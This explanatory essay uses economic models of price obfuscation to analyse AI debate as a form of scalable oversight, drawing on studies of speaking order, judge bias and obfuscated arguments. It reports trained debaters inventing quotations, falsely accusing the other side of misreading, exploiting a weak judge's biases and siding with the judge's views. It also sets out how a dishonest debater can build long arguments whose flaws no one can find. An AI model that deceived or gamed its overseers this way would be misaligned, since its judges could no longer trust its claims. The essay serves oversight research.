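If debaters speak in turn, the second speaker can see the first speaker's format before choosing its own. An honest second speaker can copy that format, which lets the judge compare the cases and reach the right verdict, while a dishonest one can choose the format that is hardest to compare with the first. If no two different formats can be compared, the judge's accuracy is 100% when the honest debater speaks second and 50% when it speaks first.

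The organiser of a real debate doesn't know which debater is honest, but can toss a coin to decide the order. If no two formats can be compared, this gives an average accuracy of 75% however many formats there are. That is no better than simultaneous choice when there are two formats, but much better when there are ten. A random order is worse than simultaneous choice if there are four formats and each is incomparable with just one of the others, because it still gives 75% while simultaneous choice gives 87.5%.

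The organiser could also run the debate twice, once in each order. In the model, an honest debater always wins when it speaks second, so a debater that wins in both orders must be honest. If the second speaker wins each time, the organiser learns that the judge could not compare the cases.

These results depend on copying the opponent's format, which may not work as well for arguments as for currencies. A true answer may have a good historical case but no good statistical one. And a judge who cannot read statistics will be no better off with two statistical arguments than with one. If the judge can compare two such arguments only 40% of the time, an honest debater that copies the format wins 70% of the time.

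In the Google DeepMind training run, Bob, the critic, always speaks second, so he can choose terms that make Alice's error easiest to see if she is wrong, or terms the judge finds hardest to weigh if she is right. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by restricting its reasoning, Bob learned to invent quotations and to claim that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply made her solutions under the weaker judge nearly as accurate as those trained with the normal judge and no reply. This fits the model, but a reply could help for other reasons, and Alice used part of hers to write in capital letters and make accusations.

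Experiments on speaking order have had conflicting results. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI judge favoured the second speaker in debates on moral and other subjective questions. In a study by Liu and colleagues, human judges of debates about detective mysteries were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But that study used only four stories and kept the same speaking order throughout each one, so the gap may reflect a difference between the stories. Neither experiment tests copying, because the debaters were not told to choose formats strategically.

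### Whether clearer formats can mislead the judge

In the market, merging two currencies could raise prices, but in a debate with fixed roles, making formats easier to compare can never reduce the judge's accuracy in equilibrium. Suppose the chance of comparison rises for some pairs of formats and falls for none. The honest debater can keep its old mix of formats, and the judge can then compare the cases at least as often as before, whatever the opponent does, so the value of the game cannot fall.

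In the pricing model, merging the two central currencies raised prices because it gave firms in the middle of the price range a reason to avoid comparison. In a debate, the same merger would leave the judge's accuracy at 75%, because the debaters' roles are fixed and neither debater corresponds to a mid-priced firm. This result does not cover rules that allow a new format, which may give the dishonest debater another way to avoid comparison.

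A 2026 blog post describes an experiment that might seem to contradict this. Two language models debated questions about invented countries, using a full description that the judge could not see. The judge could ask another model that had the description a limited number of yes-or-no questions. A large judge model chose the false answer in 1.9% of debates with no questions, 8.8% with one, 9.4% with two, and 5.3% with five. A smaller judge's error rate rose from 18.6% with no questions to 26.1% with two.

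So more checking made the verdicts worse because the judges misused the answers. This differs from why the merger raised prices. The debaters could not have changed their strategy in response to the checking, because the judges read the same transcripts however many questions there were. Sometimes a judge asked about an essentially true statement by the honest debater, and the other model rejected it on a technicality. At other times a judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and gave that side credit for it. The large judge made no mistakes in a smaller set of 39 debates with 20 questions each. This kind of error cannot occur in the seller model, because a buyer there either compares correctly or not at all.

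### When debaters choose their answers

Outside experiments, nobody can assign a debater to defend the true answer, because nobody knows which answer is true. In the original proposal for AI debate, both debaters choose what to defend, and in DeepMind's version Alice does. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested an intermediate case, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given if simply asked. When that answer was wrong, judges accepted it less often than when a lone AI adviser argued for its own choice.

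If debaters care only about winning and true answers are no harder to find than false ones, they should choose true answers. Switching from a false answer to a true one raises a debater's chance of winning by π/2 against any opponent and with any pair of formats. Hiding can reduce this advantage to zero but cannot make it negative.

True answers are often harder to find than false ones, however. Suppose that Alice can work out the true answer with some effort or give a false one with none, and that Bob knows which she has done and must argue against her answer. If they choose formats simultaneously, she wins with probability (1 + v*)/2 if her answer is true and (1 − v*)/2 if it is false. The difference is v*, so she will do the work only if the effort is worth less to her than v* times the reward for winning. With two incomparable formats, she will put in effort worth up to half the reward,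 but with ten she will put in only up to a tenth. So besides letting false answers through, poor comparability makes a model in training less likely to produce true ones.

The market's perverse result returns if both debaters choose how good an answer to give and there are many grades of quality. Suppose each debater chooses how much effort to put in, and a judge who can compare the answers always prefers the one that took more effort. In one equilibrium with the formats from the currency merger, debaters put careful answers in the central formats and careless ones in the obscure formats. Average effort, as a share of the reward for winning, is then half the chance that the judge can compare a zero-effort answer with its rival. The merger makes the set of formats clearer but lowers that chance from 43% to 33%, so average effort falls from 21% of the reward to 17% and the answers get worse.

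This could matter for research reports, plans or software, which can be partly right. It would not happen if every answer were simply true or false, because comparison would always favour the true answer. It also does not apply when one side only criticises. Kenton and colleagues tried training in which the judge saw two solutions side by side, which is closer to the market. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, though this seems to have happened because the judge preferred qualities other than correctness.

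Debaters may also choose an answer because they expect the judge to like it. Carro and colleagues told models that the judge was a person whose views conflicted with the model's usual answer, then asked which side they wanted to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side. In the seller model, this would never benefit the seller, because no buyer begins with a preference for the more expensive offer.

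### A judge who does not know he is lost

The accuracy formula assumes that a judge who cannot compare two arguments knows this and tosses a coin. The human experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* allows a rough check of whether judges do know. Participants were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate. If every verdict came from either a correct comparison or a coin toss, about 23% came from correct comparisons. If people also knew when they had compared correctly, the most confident verdicts, about 28% of the total, would include all of these and be right about 91% of the time. In fact, they were right 75% of the time. Confidence was therefore somewhat informative, but many people who felt sure had not compared the arguments correctly.

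People who realise that they cannot compare two arguments may follow a default rather than choose at random. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed an experiment in which people answered factual questions with help from a language model. They suggest that people often gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. In a debate between a proposer and a critic, a judge with the same habit would side with the proposer when unsure. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in 14 of 20 experimental conditions, at least 70% of the judge's errors came from siding with a wrong proposer. Some judges may instead favour an answer because of its position. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small AI judge reversed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, compared with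 12% to 15% for stronger judges.

The choice of default matters a good deal when a debate is used to check a single answer. A judge who sides with the proposer when unsure accepts every true answer but rejects a false one only with probability v*, which is 1/2 for two incomparable formats. The choice matters less in training. This default raises Alice's chance of winning whether her answer is true or false, but a true answer is still more likely to win by v*, so she has the same incentive to find the truth.

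A judge who compares two arguments wrongly and trusts the result is a more serious problem than one who cannot compare them. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked language models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. When two metric lengths were close, the true difference explained only 2% of the variation in one model's preferences. Two cues, which length had the larger number and which had the larger unit, together explained 76%. The model's errors were predictable, so a debater could exploit them.

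A judge's bias toward one style does more harm when only one side can exploit it. Suppose a judge always decides correctly when two arguments are in the same style, but picks the technical argument 80% of the time when the other is plain. If the honest debater has to write plainly, its opponent will write technically and the judge will be right only 20% of the time. If both can choose, the honest debater uses the technical style 80% of the time, its opponent uses it 20% of the time, and the judge is right in 84% of debates. A judge who tossed a coin whenever the styles differed would be right in only 75%, because the bias now helps the honest side as well.

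This result fails if technical arguments are also hard to compare with each other. Both debaters will still write technically, even if the judge is then right only 60% of the time. He would be right every time if both wrote plainly, but a debater who wrote plainly while the other wrote technically would be at a disadvantage. A rule against technical language would help, as the word limit did in DeepMind's training.

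Liu and colleagues rewrote one debater's arguments to exploit a bias and left the other's unchanged, which is closer to the one-sided case. The 8.6-point shift they found therefore measures the gain from manipulation before the opponent adapts. Only 30% of their participants could identify the manipulated side.

A judge's average error rate can also be misleading. The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that trained debaters may steer a debate towards questions that people rarely face, where a judge who is usually reliable could be wrong most of the time. It proposes letting the critic overwrite a small share of the judge's answers, so that the proposer can win only with an argument that survives those errors. It is difficult to decide which set of questions that share should be taken from. If it is taken from the questions people normally face, the debaters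 may end up arguing almost entirely about the few whose answers were overwritten.

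## How sellers exploit buyers who judge by a sample

A buyer who can compare any two prices may still choose badly if he looks at only a few of them. In Spiegler's 2006 model, a new bank customer looks up one fee at each bank and takes it as typical of that bank's other fees. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this kind of error "belief in the law of small numbers", because people expect even a tiny sample to look like the whole it came from.

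The buyer's procedure comes from *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998), which calls it S(1). In one example, a newcomer to a town tries each route to work once and then always takes the one that went best. If a baseball game blocked the best road on the day he tried it, he never learns that it is the best. Under the more general S(K) procedure, he tries each option K times and chooses the one with the best average. In the paper's games every player chooses this way, and as K grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. But in one game a larger K leaves everybody with less, because better-informed players all choose the action that leaves the others with nothing. In Spiegler's market only the buyers sample, and the firms know that they do.

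### What a firm gains from an uneven offer

Each of n firms offers a service with very many dimensions, such as the separate services of a bank or the contingencies that an insurance policy covers. Every dimension is equally important, is worth £1 to the buyer and costs nothing to provide. If the buyer keeps x of that £1, the dimension's price is 1 − x. Each firm chooses how x varies across its dimensions, and μ is the average of x.

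The buyer draws one dimension at random from each firm, picks the firm with the highest x and chooses at random if there is a tie. He then uses the firm's services in general, so on average he receives μ and not the x that attracted him. The firm's profit per buyer in the market is

(1 − μ) × the probability that the buyer chooses it.

The model also fits a single service whose price or quality varies from one occasion to the next. Someone with a leaking pipe may have heard one story about each of several plumbers, and he calls the one he heard the best story about.

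If each firm had to offer the same terms on every dimension, one draw would reveal the whole offer and competition would push prices to zero, as in Bertrand's market. Once firms can vary their terms across dimensions, zero prices are no longer an equilibrium, because a firm could profit by raising half of its prices to £1. It would lose the buyers who saw one of the raised prices, but it would keep its usual share of those who saw a zero price, and they would pay 50p on average.

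A firm earns more by charging uneven prices because the price that attracts a buyer can differ from the prices he later pays. Suppose two of three firms spread their prices evenly between zero and £1. If the third charges 50p for everything, it undercuts both rivals a quarter of the time and earns an average of 12.5p per buyer in the market. If it gives half its services away and charges £1 for the rest, its average price is still 50p, but it attracts half the buyers and earns 25p.

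### Why more competitors do not lower the average price

Let H(x) be the probability that a firm wins a buyer who has drawn x from it. In equilibrium, H must be a straight line over the values of x that firms use. If it were curved, a firm could move some of its prices further apart or closer together, keep the same average and win more buyers. The line starts at zero, because the worst possible draw never wins when all firms follow the same strategy.

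When H is a straight line, a firm can do just as well with a very crude offer that has the same average. It gives away a fraction α of its services and charges £1 for the others, which earns

(1 − α) × αH(1).

This is largest at α = 1/2, whatever H(1) is. Extra rivals reduce H(1), and so reduce the firm's profit, but they don't change the α that maximises it. The average price therefore stays at 50p however many firms there are.

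The rest of the equilibrium follows. Each firm wins 1/n of the buyers, which requires H(1) = 2/n and so H(x) = 2x/n. A draw below 1 wins only if all n − 1 rival draws are lower, so H(x) is also G(x)^(n−1), where G(x) is the fraction of a firm's dimensions that give the buyer x or less. This gives

G(x) = (2x/n)^(1/(n−1))

for x between 0 and a limit b. No dimension gives the buyer a share between b and 1, and the remaining dimensions are free. The fraction that is not free, A, solves Aⁿ − 2A + 1 = 0, and b = (n/2)A^(n−1).

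For two firms, A = 1 and b = 1, so prices are spread evenly between zero and £1. For three firms, A is about 0.62. Each firm gives away about 38% of its services, and on the rest the buyer's share lies between 0 and about 0.57, so prices run from 43p to £1. The same formulas give the other rows below. The fourth column is the price the buyer expects to pay on average if he takes the winning draw as typical of the firm.

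| Firms | Services given away | Prices of the other services | Average price the buyer expects | Average price he pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 0p to £1 | 33p | 50p |
| 3 | 38% | 43p to £1 | 15p | 50p |
| 4 | 46% | 68p to £1 | 7p | 50p |
| 6 | 49% | 90p to £1 | 2p | 50p |
| Very many | 50% | £1 | 0p | 50p |

Each new firm causes a mean-preserving spread, which moves prices towards the extremes without changing their average. The standard deviation rises from 29p with two firms to 42p with three, and approaches 50p as more enter. The firms' combined profit stays at 50p per buyer and dimension. As firms enter, a buyer comparing fees sees more free services, so the market seems to improve, but he pays as much as before.

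Firms in this model spread their prices to confuse buyers. When there are four or more firms, a firm that charged one price for everything would earn less. Against three rivals playing the equilibrium, it could earn at most 10.9p per buyer, compared with 12.5p from spreading its prices. In the currency model, by contrast, firms randomised to keep their rivals guessing, and any single price in the range earned the same profit.

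This is the only symmetric equilibrium, and with two firms it is the only equilibrium. In any asymmetric equilibrium with more than two firms, every firm would leave buyers an average share of at most one half.

### Prices below cost

The figures for three or more firms assume, as Spiegler does in a 2005 draft, that no price falls below zero. According to *Partially Directed Search for Prices* (Mauring, 2021), the lowest prices in the published model are below cost when there are at least three firms, and they fall further as firms enter. Removing the floor from the draft's derivation produces the same pattern, and the formula for G(x) then holds up to x = n/2. With three firms, about 18% of services have a negative price, and the lowest is −50p, meaning the seller pays the buyer 50p to use the service. With ten firms, the lowest price is −£4, while about 65% of services cost more than 90p.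 The average price is still 50p, and Spiegler concludes in the published version, as in the draft, that firms respond to competition by obfuscating more instead of pricing more competitively.

A loss leader is a product sold below cost to bring in customers. In this model, fierce competition leads firms to use loss leaders but does not lower the buyer's total bill. Each service attracts some customers and also earns revenue from customers whom other services attracted. As the number of rivals grows, a moderately priced service attracts hardly anyone, so the firm prices some services very low to attract buyers and others very high to make money from those buyers.

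Other explanations don't require the buyer to make a mistake. Spiegler discusses one by Rajiv Lal and Carmen Matutes, in which shoppers know that a shop will charge high prices for whatever it doesn't advertise, and stay away unless it advertises a bargain that makes the trip worthwhile. In *Loss Leading as an Exploitative Practice*, Chen and Rey (2011) consider large retailers whose smaller rivals carry fewer products. The large retailer sells the products that both carry below cost, which lets it charge one-stop shoppers differently from people who visit several shops.

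Mauring cites industry figures showing that about 60% of price promotions worldwide fail to break even. Price cuts on consumer goods in the United States and the euro area are also rarer but larger than price rises, as they would be if firms charged high prices most of the time and offered a few deep discounts. Both facts fit Spiegler's model, but they don't show that buyers are mistaken, because Mauring derives the same pattern for buyers with correct beliefs.

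Which policy works best depends on the explanation. Chen and Rey find that a ban on selling below cost would benefit consumers and the smaller shops. In Spiegler's market, the same ban would make prices less extreme but leave the average at 50p. A price cap would work better there, because the average price is always half the maximum a firm can charge. With a cap of 80p, buyers would pay 40p on average.

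### When firms also choose quality

So far the firms' tactics have only moved money from buyers to firms. They also cause waste if firms can choose the quality of each service and extra spending on quality brings diminishing returns. The buyer now samples one service per firm and chooses the firm whose sampled service has the best value, meaning quality minus price.

A firm always provides a given value in the cheapest way it can. To make a service more attractive, it first keeps the quality at the efficient level and cuts the price. Once the price is zero, it can do so only by improving the service beyond the point where the improvement is worth its cost. With enough firms in the market, every firm does this with some of its services.

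Suppose that spending £c on a service makes it worth £2√c to the buyer. The efficient choice is to spend £1, which creates £2 of value and a surplus of £1. With up to four firms, Spiegler's formulas give efficient quality on every service. With ten firms, about one service in ten costs more than the efficient £1 to provide. The most expensive costs the firm £4, is worth £4 to the buyer and is given away free, so it creates no surplus.

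The firms' combined profit does not depend on their number, so buyers bear the whole loss. In this example, the firms together always keep 50p per service. The buyer also gets 50p with four firms, but only 47p with ten and about 23p with a hundred. Adding competitors now makes buyers worse off, which it did not do when only prices could vary.

### Leaving a better alternative

Buyers in these markets do badly, but they have no alternative. Spiegler next gives them one whose true value they know. For example, an employer might run a scheme that charges 20p for each service worth £1. The buyer keeps 80p, compared with the 50p he gets on average from a bank.

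A good alternative makes the banks' prices as uneven as possible, rather than disciplining them as one might expect. No buyer would leave the scheme for a fee above 20p, so a bank that charges 60p for a service might as well charge £1. The revenue from that fee lets it compete hard on its other services. If there are at least three banks and fees can't fall below zero, each bank charges £1 for half its services and nothing for the rest.

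A buyer leaves the scheme if he sees at least one free service. With three banks, he leaves seven times in eight and then loses 30p per service on average. With ten banks, he leaves over 99.9% of the time. Buyers would be better off if the law barred them from the market. They mistakenly give one fee the same weight as full knowledge of the scheme, and they forget that the bank, unlike the scheme, set its fees with people like them in mind.

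Spiegler also considers a buyer who doesn't know the value of his alternative and samples it as he samples the firms. If the alternative's terms vary continuously, the firms still give buyers one half on average, so a good alternative again fails to improve the firms' offers.

### Larger samples

A more careful buyer might look up K fees at each firm and compare the averages. Spiegler did not solve the general S(K) market, but he found a lower bound on the firms' combined profit per buyer, as a share of the surplus:

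K^K/(K + 1)^(K+1).

The bound comes from an offer that any firm can make. The firm gives away K out of every K + 1 services and charges £1 for the other, so its average price is £1/(K + 1). The probability that all K of the fees a buyer looks up are zero is (K/(K + 1))^K. No rival can then look better, and even if all n firms look equally good, the firm wins one such buyer in n. Each firm can therefore earn at least 1/n of the product of this average price and this probability, and the n firms together earn at least the whole product.

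The bound is 0.25 for K = 1, about 0.15 for K = 2 and 0.035 for K = 10. It shows that firms keep some profit however large the buyer's fixed sample is, but it doesn't show how much. For K = 1 their actual profit is 0.5, twice the bound.

The model has an exact answer in one extreme case, where buyers know of an alternative that gives them everything free. All firms then make the simple offer, and as their number grows, their combined profit approaches 1/(K + 1). With K = 10, the buyer sees ten free services at roughly four firms in ten. He cannot tell these firms from the free alternative, so when there are very many of them he almost always ends up with one and pays about 9p per service on average instead of nothing.

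Looking up more fees at each firm reduces the profit that firms can be sure of, but looking up fees at more firms does not. In the model, n can stand for the number of firms that a buyer knows about, and he pays 50p on average whether he looks up one fee at each of two banks or at each of twenty.

### What the buyer fails to infer

The buyer would be right to trust a single fee if each firm offered the same terms on everything it sold, but firms have no reason to do so. He overlooks the variation within each firm and the motive behind it. In equilibrium, all firms have the same average fee, so he can't use the fee he sees to work out which is cheaper.

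A buyer who understood this would have no reason to follow the sample or to ignore it. If all buyers ignored it and chose at random, the firms would charge £1 for everything. Buyers' habit of following the sample lets firms exploit them, but it also keeps the average price down to 50p. Mauring reaches a similar conclusion in a related model, where prices are lowest when every buyer starts with the firm that showed him the best price.

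Spiegler finds that rational but poorly informed buyers could produce the same market, since they are indifferent between the firms and might as well pick the best draw. But other equilibria would exist too, including one in which every price is £1. Rational buyers would never reproduce the result about the employer's scheme, because they would not keep giving up 80p for an average of 50p.

The buyer also never notices that one firm may be better on some dimensions and worse on others. In *Buridanic Competition*, Bachi and Spiegler (2014) later modelled buyers who notice this trade-off and dislike it. These buyers stay with their default unless one offer beats another outright, and judge by a single random attribute only when they have no default.

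### How this differs from ordinary search

In most economic models of search, a buyer pays the price he finds, and his difficulty is the time and trouble of finding it. Ellison and Wolitzky (2012), in *A search cost model of obfuscation*, assume rational buyers who face this difficulty and let firms make their own prices slower to discover. Grubb (2015), in *Failing to Choose the Best Price*, explains that a shopper who has already spent an hour on one firm's price list may find a further hour more burdensome, and so be less willing to try a competitor. This kind of obfuscation tires the buyer but doesn't mislead him. In Spiegler's market, looking up a fee takes no time or trouble, but the buyer gets a different set of prices from the one he looked up.

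Mauring combines the two. Her buyers see one price from each firm and visit the cheapest-looking firm first, but they learn what they will actually pay before they buy, and can go elsewhere at a cost. The average mark-up then equals the cost of trying one more firm. With four firms, no production costs and a search cost of 5p, prices run from −10p to 10p and average 5p. Firms still use loss leaders, but they exploit buyers far less. The model fairly describes a supermarket shopper, who sees the total at the till, but not someone buying insurance, who may discover a gap in the policy only when he makes a claim.

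American mortgages offer some evidence that buyers do better when prices have fewer dimensions. Borrowers who considered only loans without closing fees, so that offers differed only in the interest rate, paid substantially less. They may also have been better shoppers, so the format of the loan may not account for the whole difference. Grubb reports an estimate that visiting one more broker would save a borrower over $1,000 on a $100,000 loan. The trouble of a visit can't easily explain why borrowers pass up that saving, and Grubb suggests that some may put too much trust in the few quotes they have.

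In Spiegler's model, the outcome depends on how closely the fee the buyer samples matches the fees he will pay. If he will use exactly one service and knows which, he looks up its fee, and competition drives that fee to zero. If the firm can choose which fee he sees, for instance through its advertising, it can make that fee attractive and charge nearly the full £1 for every other service.

Many real buyers check a few important terms and know little about the rest. Spiegler argues that firms will compete fully on terms that everyone checks, such as the main interest rate on an account, but not on the others. Suppose everyone checks two of ten equally important fees. Those two fall to zero. If buyers ignore the other eight, firms charge £1 for each, and the average across all ten is 80p. If buyers judge those eight by a sample of one, the average across all ten is 40p.

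## Checking a long argument by its parts

The sampling buyer has a simple counterpart in debate: a judge who has time to check only some of the steps in an argument. Suppose two debaters each present an argument of N steps. One argument is sound throughout, and the other has one false step. The judge picks K steps at random from each and can tell whether a step is true once he looks at it. If he finds the false step, he rejects that argument. Otherwise both look equally good and he tosses a coin. He misses the false step with probability 1 − K/N and then guesses wrong half the time, so he errs with probability

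(1 − K/N)/2.

A judge who checks five steps out of ten is wrong 25% of the time. If he checks five out of a hundred, he is wrong 47.5% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. To cut his error rate to 5%, he has to check 90% of the steps, however many there are. A dishonest debater can therefore make a false step harder to catch by adding true ones.

The same sampling does much less harm to a buyer, because he receives the average of the parts. An account with one £1 fee and 99 free services costs him 1p per service, so he loses little if he misses the fee. A seller who wants to earn more has to raise more of its fees, which makes buyers more likely to see one. A debater faces no such trade-off, because one false step can void a whole proof and still win the full reward. A second false step would only make the error easier to find.

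Unlike a proof, a case that rests on hundreds of studies may still hold without several of them. A dishonest debater would have to misreport many studies to reverse the conclusion, so checking a small sample is useful.

### An opponent who can point to the flaw

An opponent can tell the judge which part of an argument to check, so the judge does not have to sample at random. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) treats a computation as a network of simple logical operations with two inputs each. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that he says she got wrong. The judge reads the position Bob names, Alice's result there and the two inputs, and checks whether the result follows from the inputs. If it does, Alice wins. For a computation with s operations, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits (yes-or-no values), which is about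 23 bits for a million operations.

A transcript in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* shows an AI judge benefiting from a critic's objection. The judge had to decide whether a computer program solved a problem. On its own, it traced the three sample inputs and one trivial case, and accepted a program that was wrong. When a critic raised a specific objection about star-shaped graphs, the judge devised a test that neither debater had run and rejected the program. The transcript was chosen to illustrate success, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

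The 23-bit result assumes all-powerful debaters, so Bob always knows where the error is. If Bob finds it only with probability g, and the judge otherwise tosses a coin, the judge errs with probability (1 − g)/2. When Bob can only guess among 100 steps, the error rate is 49.5%, and the judge would do better to ignore Bob and check five steps himself.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how this problem arose in debates between people. Human debaters argued about physics questions in front of human judges, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules as they found ways for a dishonest debater to win. The new rules dealt with several tactics, including evasion and ambiguity, but a dishonest debater could still often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but the honest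 one could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. No publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor such a number in a reasonable time. The debaters are asked whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes, because a quick standard test shows that the number isn't prime and a proof shows that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says no, claiming first that there is no factor below some number X and second that there is none above it. It chooses X so that the two claims seem equally likely to be false. The honest debater knows that at least one of them is false but not which. If it could always tell, it could find a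 factor by repeatedly narrowing the range.

The honest debater can reply that there must be an error somewhere, but the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable. In both cases the judge sees a long argument in which one debater considers an error unlikely and the other considers it likely. All the steps in the honest argument are true, and so are almost all the steps in the dishonest one. Suppose the judge thinks an argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one false step in 100. If he checks five steps and finds no error, his confidence that it is sound rises only from 50% to about 51%. If he accepts "there must be an error somewhere" as a sufficient objection, long true arguments will lose, but if he never accepts it, a dishonest debater can win with any false argument that is long enough.

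Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat a judge. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number, so a failure to find an error in the proof would be evidence that there is none. In the physics arguments, the honest debater had no such difference in difficulty to point out.

They also give a recipe for constructing these arguments. The debater starts with a false answer and finds a related claim that is about as likely to be true as false. It asserts both the claim and that the claim implies the answer. In formal logic, exactly one of these assertions is false, and the debater need not know which. It can defend each in the same way, which gives four assertions, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and still only one is false.

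Honest debaters also need long arguments, so a judge who distrusted all of them would distrust honest ones too. One honest physics argument had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and an error in any one of many of those claims could have undermined it. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side on a single claim. If he is 99% sure of each of 60 independent claims, he should be only about 55% sure that all of them are true.

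Experts may know an answer because they have solved many similar problems, but an argument that a layperson can check has to spell out every shortcut. The spelled-out version may differ so much from the expert's own reasoning that the expert couldn't find an error in it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. The exception would be a type of argument in which debaters can reliably find flaws.

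### An opponent who only gives odds

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) proposes rules under which an opponent can win without finding the flaw in an argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to identify a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them knows where the flaw is, she can't do this reliably.

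In the current version of the protocol, Alice states an answer and Bob estimates the probability that the answer to the question is yes. Alice begins each round by saying whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She splits the claim into sub-claims, and Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. A random draw from these probabilities decides which sub-claims count as true for the moment, and an agreed rule turns them into a verdict on the current claim. Alice gains if the verdict differs from Bob's estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other. She then picks one sub-claim for the next round. In the last round, the human judge's answer replaces the random draw.

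Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten steps, all of which must be true for the answer to be right. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that her answer has no chance of being right and that exactly one step is false, with each equally likely to be the one. Each step then has a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with there being no chance that all ten are. (If the ten estimates were independent, they would imply a 35% chance that all ten steps were true.) Alice picks a step and bets that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the judge finds the step true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing.

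If all ten steps are true and Bob dishonestly gives the same estimates, Alice gains 0.1 every time. Her rewards therefore differ between a true argument and a false one, but only slightly. If each step depends on ten smaller steps, and each of those on ten more, the difference shrinks to 0.001. Detecting it in training would take an enormous number of debates.

The protocol therefore works well only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. The ten-step argument has ρ = 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certainly false. If a conclusion needs the support of most studies and two thirds support it, ρ is only 4. To deny the conclusion outright, Bob then has to be wrong by at least 1/4 about some study, which gives an honest Alice a larger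 error to expose. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so Bob can't profit by lying early and telling the truth later.

The main theorem in the original 2025 paper was wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) corrects the definition of stability that caused the error. The new definition uses each sub-claim's marginal, or overall, probability, where the original used its conditional probability, meaning its probability given the answers to earlier sub-claims. In the ten-step example, every step has a marginal probability of 90%, but if the first nine are true, the tenth is certainly false.

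With the corrected definition, an honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer all its sub-claims is guaranteed a minimum average reward, whatever Bob does. For any Alice, some Bob can also keep her average reward roughly proportional to the share of questions she answers correctly. This Bob needs more computing power than Alice by a factor that grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. The factor is already about a billion for ten sub-claims, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

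The proof shows that such a Bob exists but doesn't provide a way to train him, because the procedure that constructs him requires the right answers. Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. In a comment on the 2025 post, Irving warned that a stronger Alice could make arguments that she can navigate and Bob can't defend against.

### Rules that make fragile arguments lose

Li and colleagues use the same stability condition in a simpler debate. Alice breaks her answer into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Bob wins at once if he can show that the argument is too fragile. Otherwise he picks one sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. The judge decides whether the last sub-claim they reach is true. Bob only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not which of them are false.

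Fractional block sensitivity, the ρ in the stability condition, measures fragility. A set of sub-claims is critical if reversing all of Alice's answers to them would overturn her conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, keeping the total as small as possible while the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. That total is ρ. He then picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ.

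If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a critical set, because correcting them all would produce the right conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

| Alice's argument | Smallest critical sets | Weights | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 600 papers support the claim, and she says 400 do | Any 100 of the 400 | 1/100 for each of the 400 | 4 |
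| Most of 99 papers support the claim, and she says 50 do | Any one of the 50 | 1 for each of the 50 | 50 |
| All N steps are true | Any one step | 1 for each step | N |

In the first row, if no more than half of the 600 papers support the claim, Alice must be wrong about at least 100 of the 400. Bob therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false sub-claim by checking one of the 400 at random. In the second row, a single false sub-claim is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob has to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding it. A conjunction also fails if one step is false. If only one of its N steps is false, a single check finds it with probability 1/N, the same as for a judge who samples blindly.

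The weights matter most when some sub-claims are more important than others. Suppose the conclusion depends on both the majority of 600 papers and the result of one safety trial. The trial gets a weight of 1 and the 400 papers share a weight of 4, so ρ = 5 and Bob checks the trial one time in five. If he gave all 401 sub-claims equal weight, he would check the trial only one time in 401, and Alice could safely lie about it.

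If the argument has d levels of sub-claims, a debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. To catch it almost every time, the organiser needs to run roughly in proportion to ρ^d debates. With ρ = 4 and three levels, one debate in 64 catches a false answer, and about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If each claim has 99 sub-claims, checking everything would take 970,299 judgments. If each level is instead a conjunction of ten steps, ρ^d is 1,000, the same as the total number of judgments, so sampling saves nothing.

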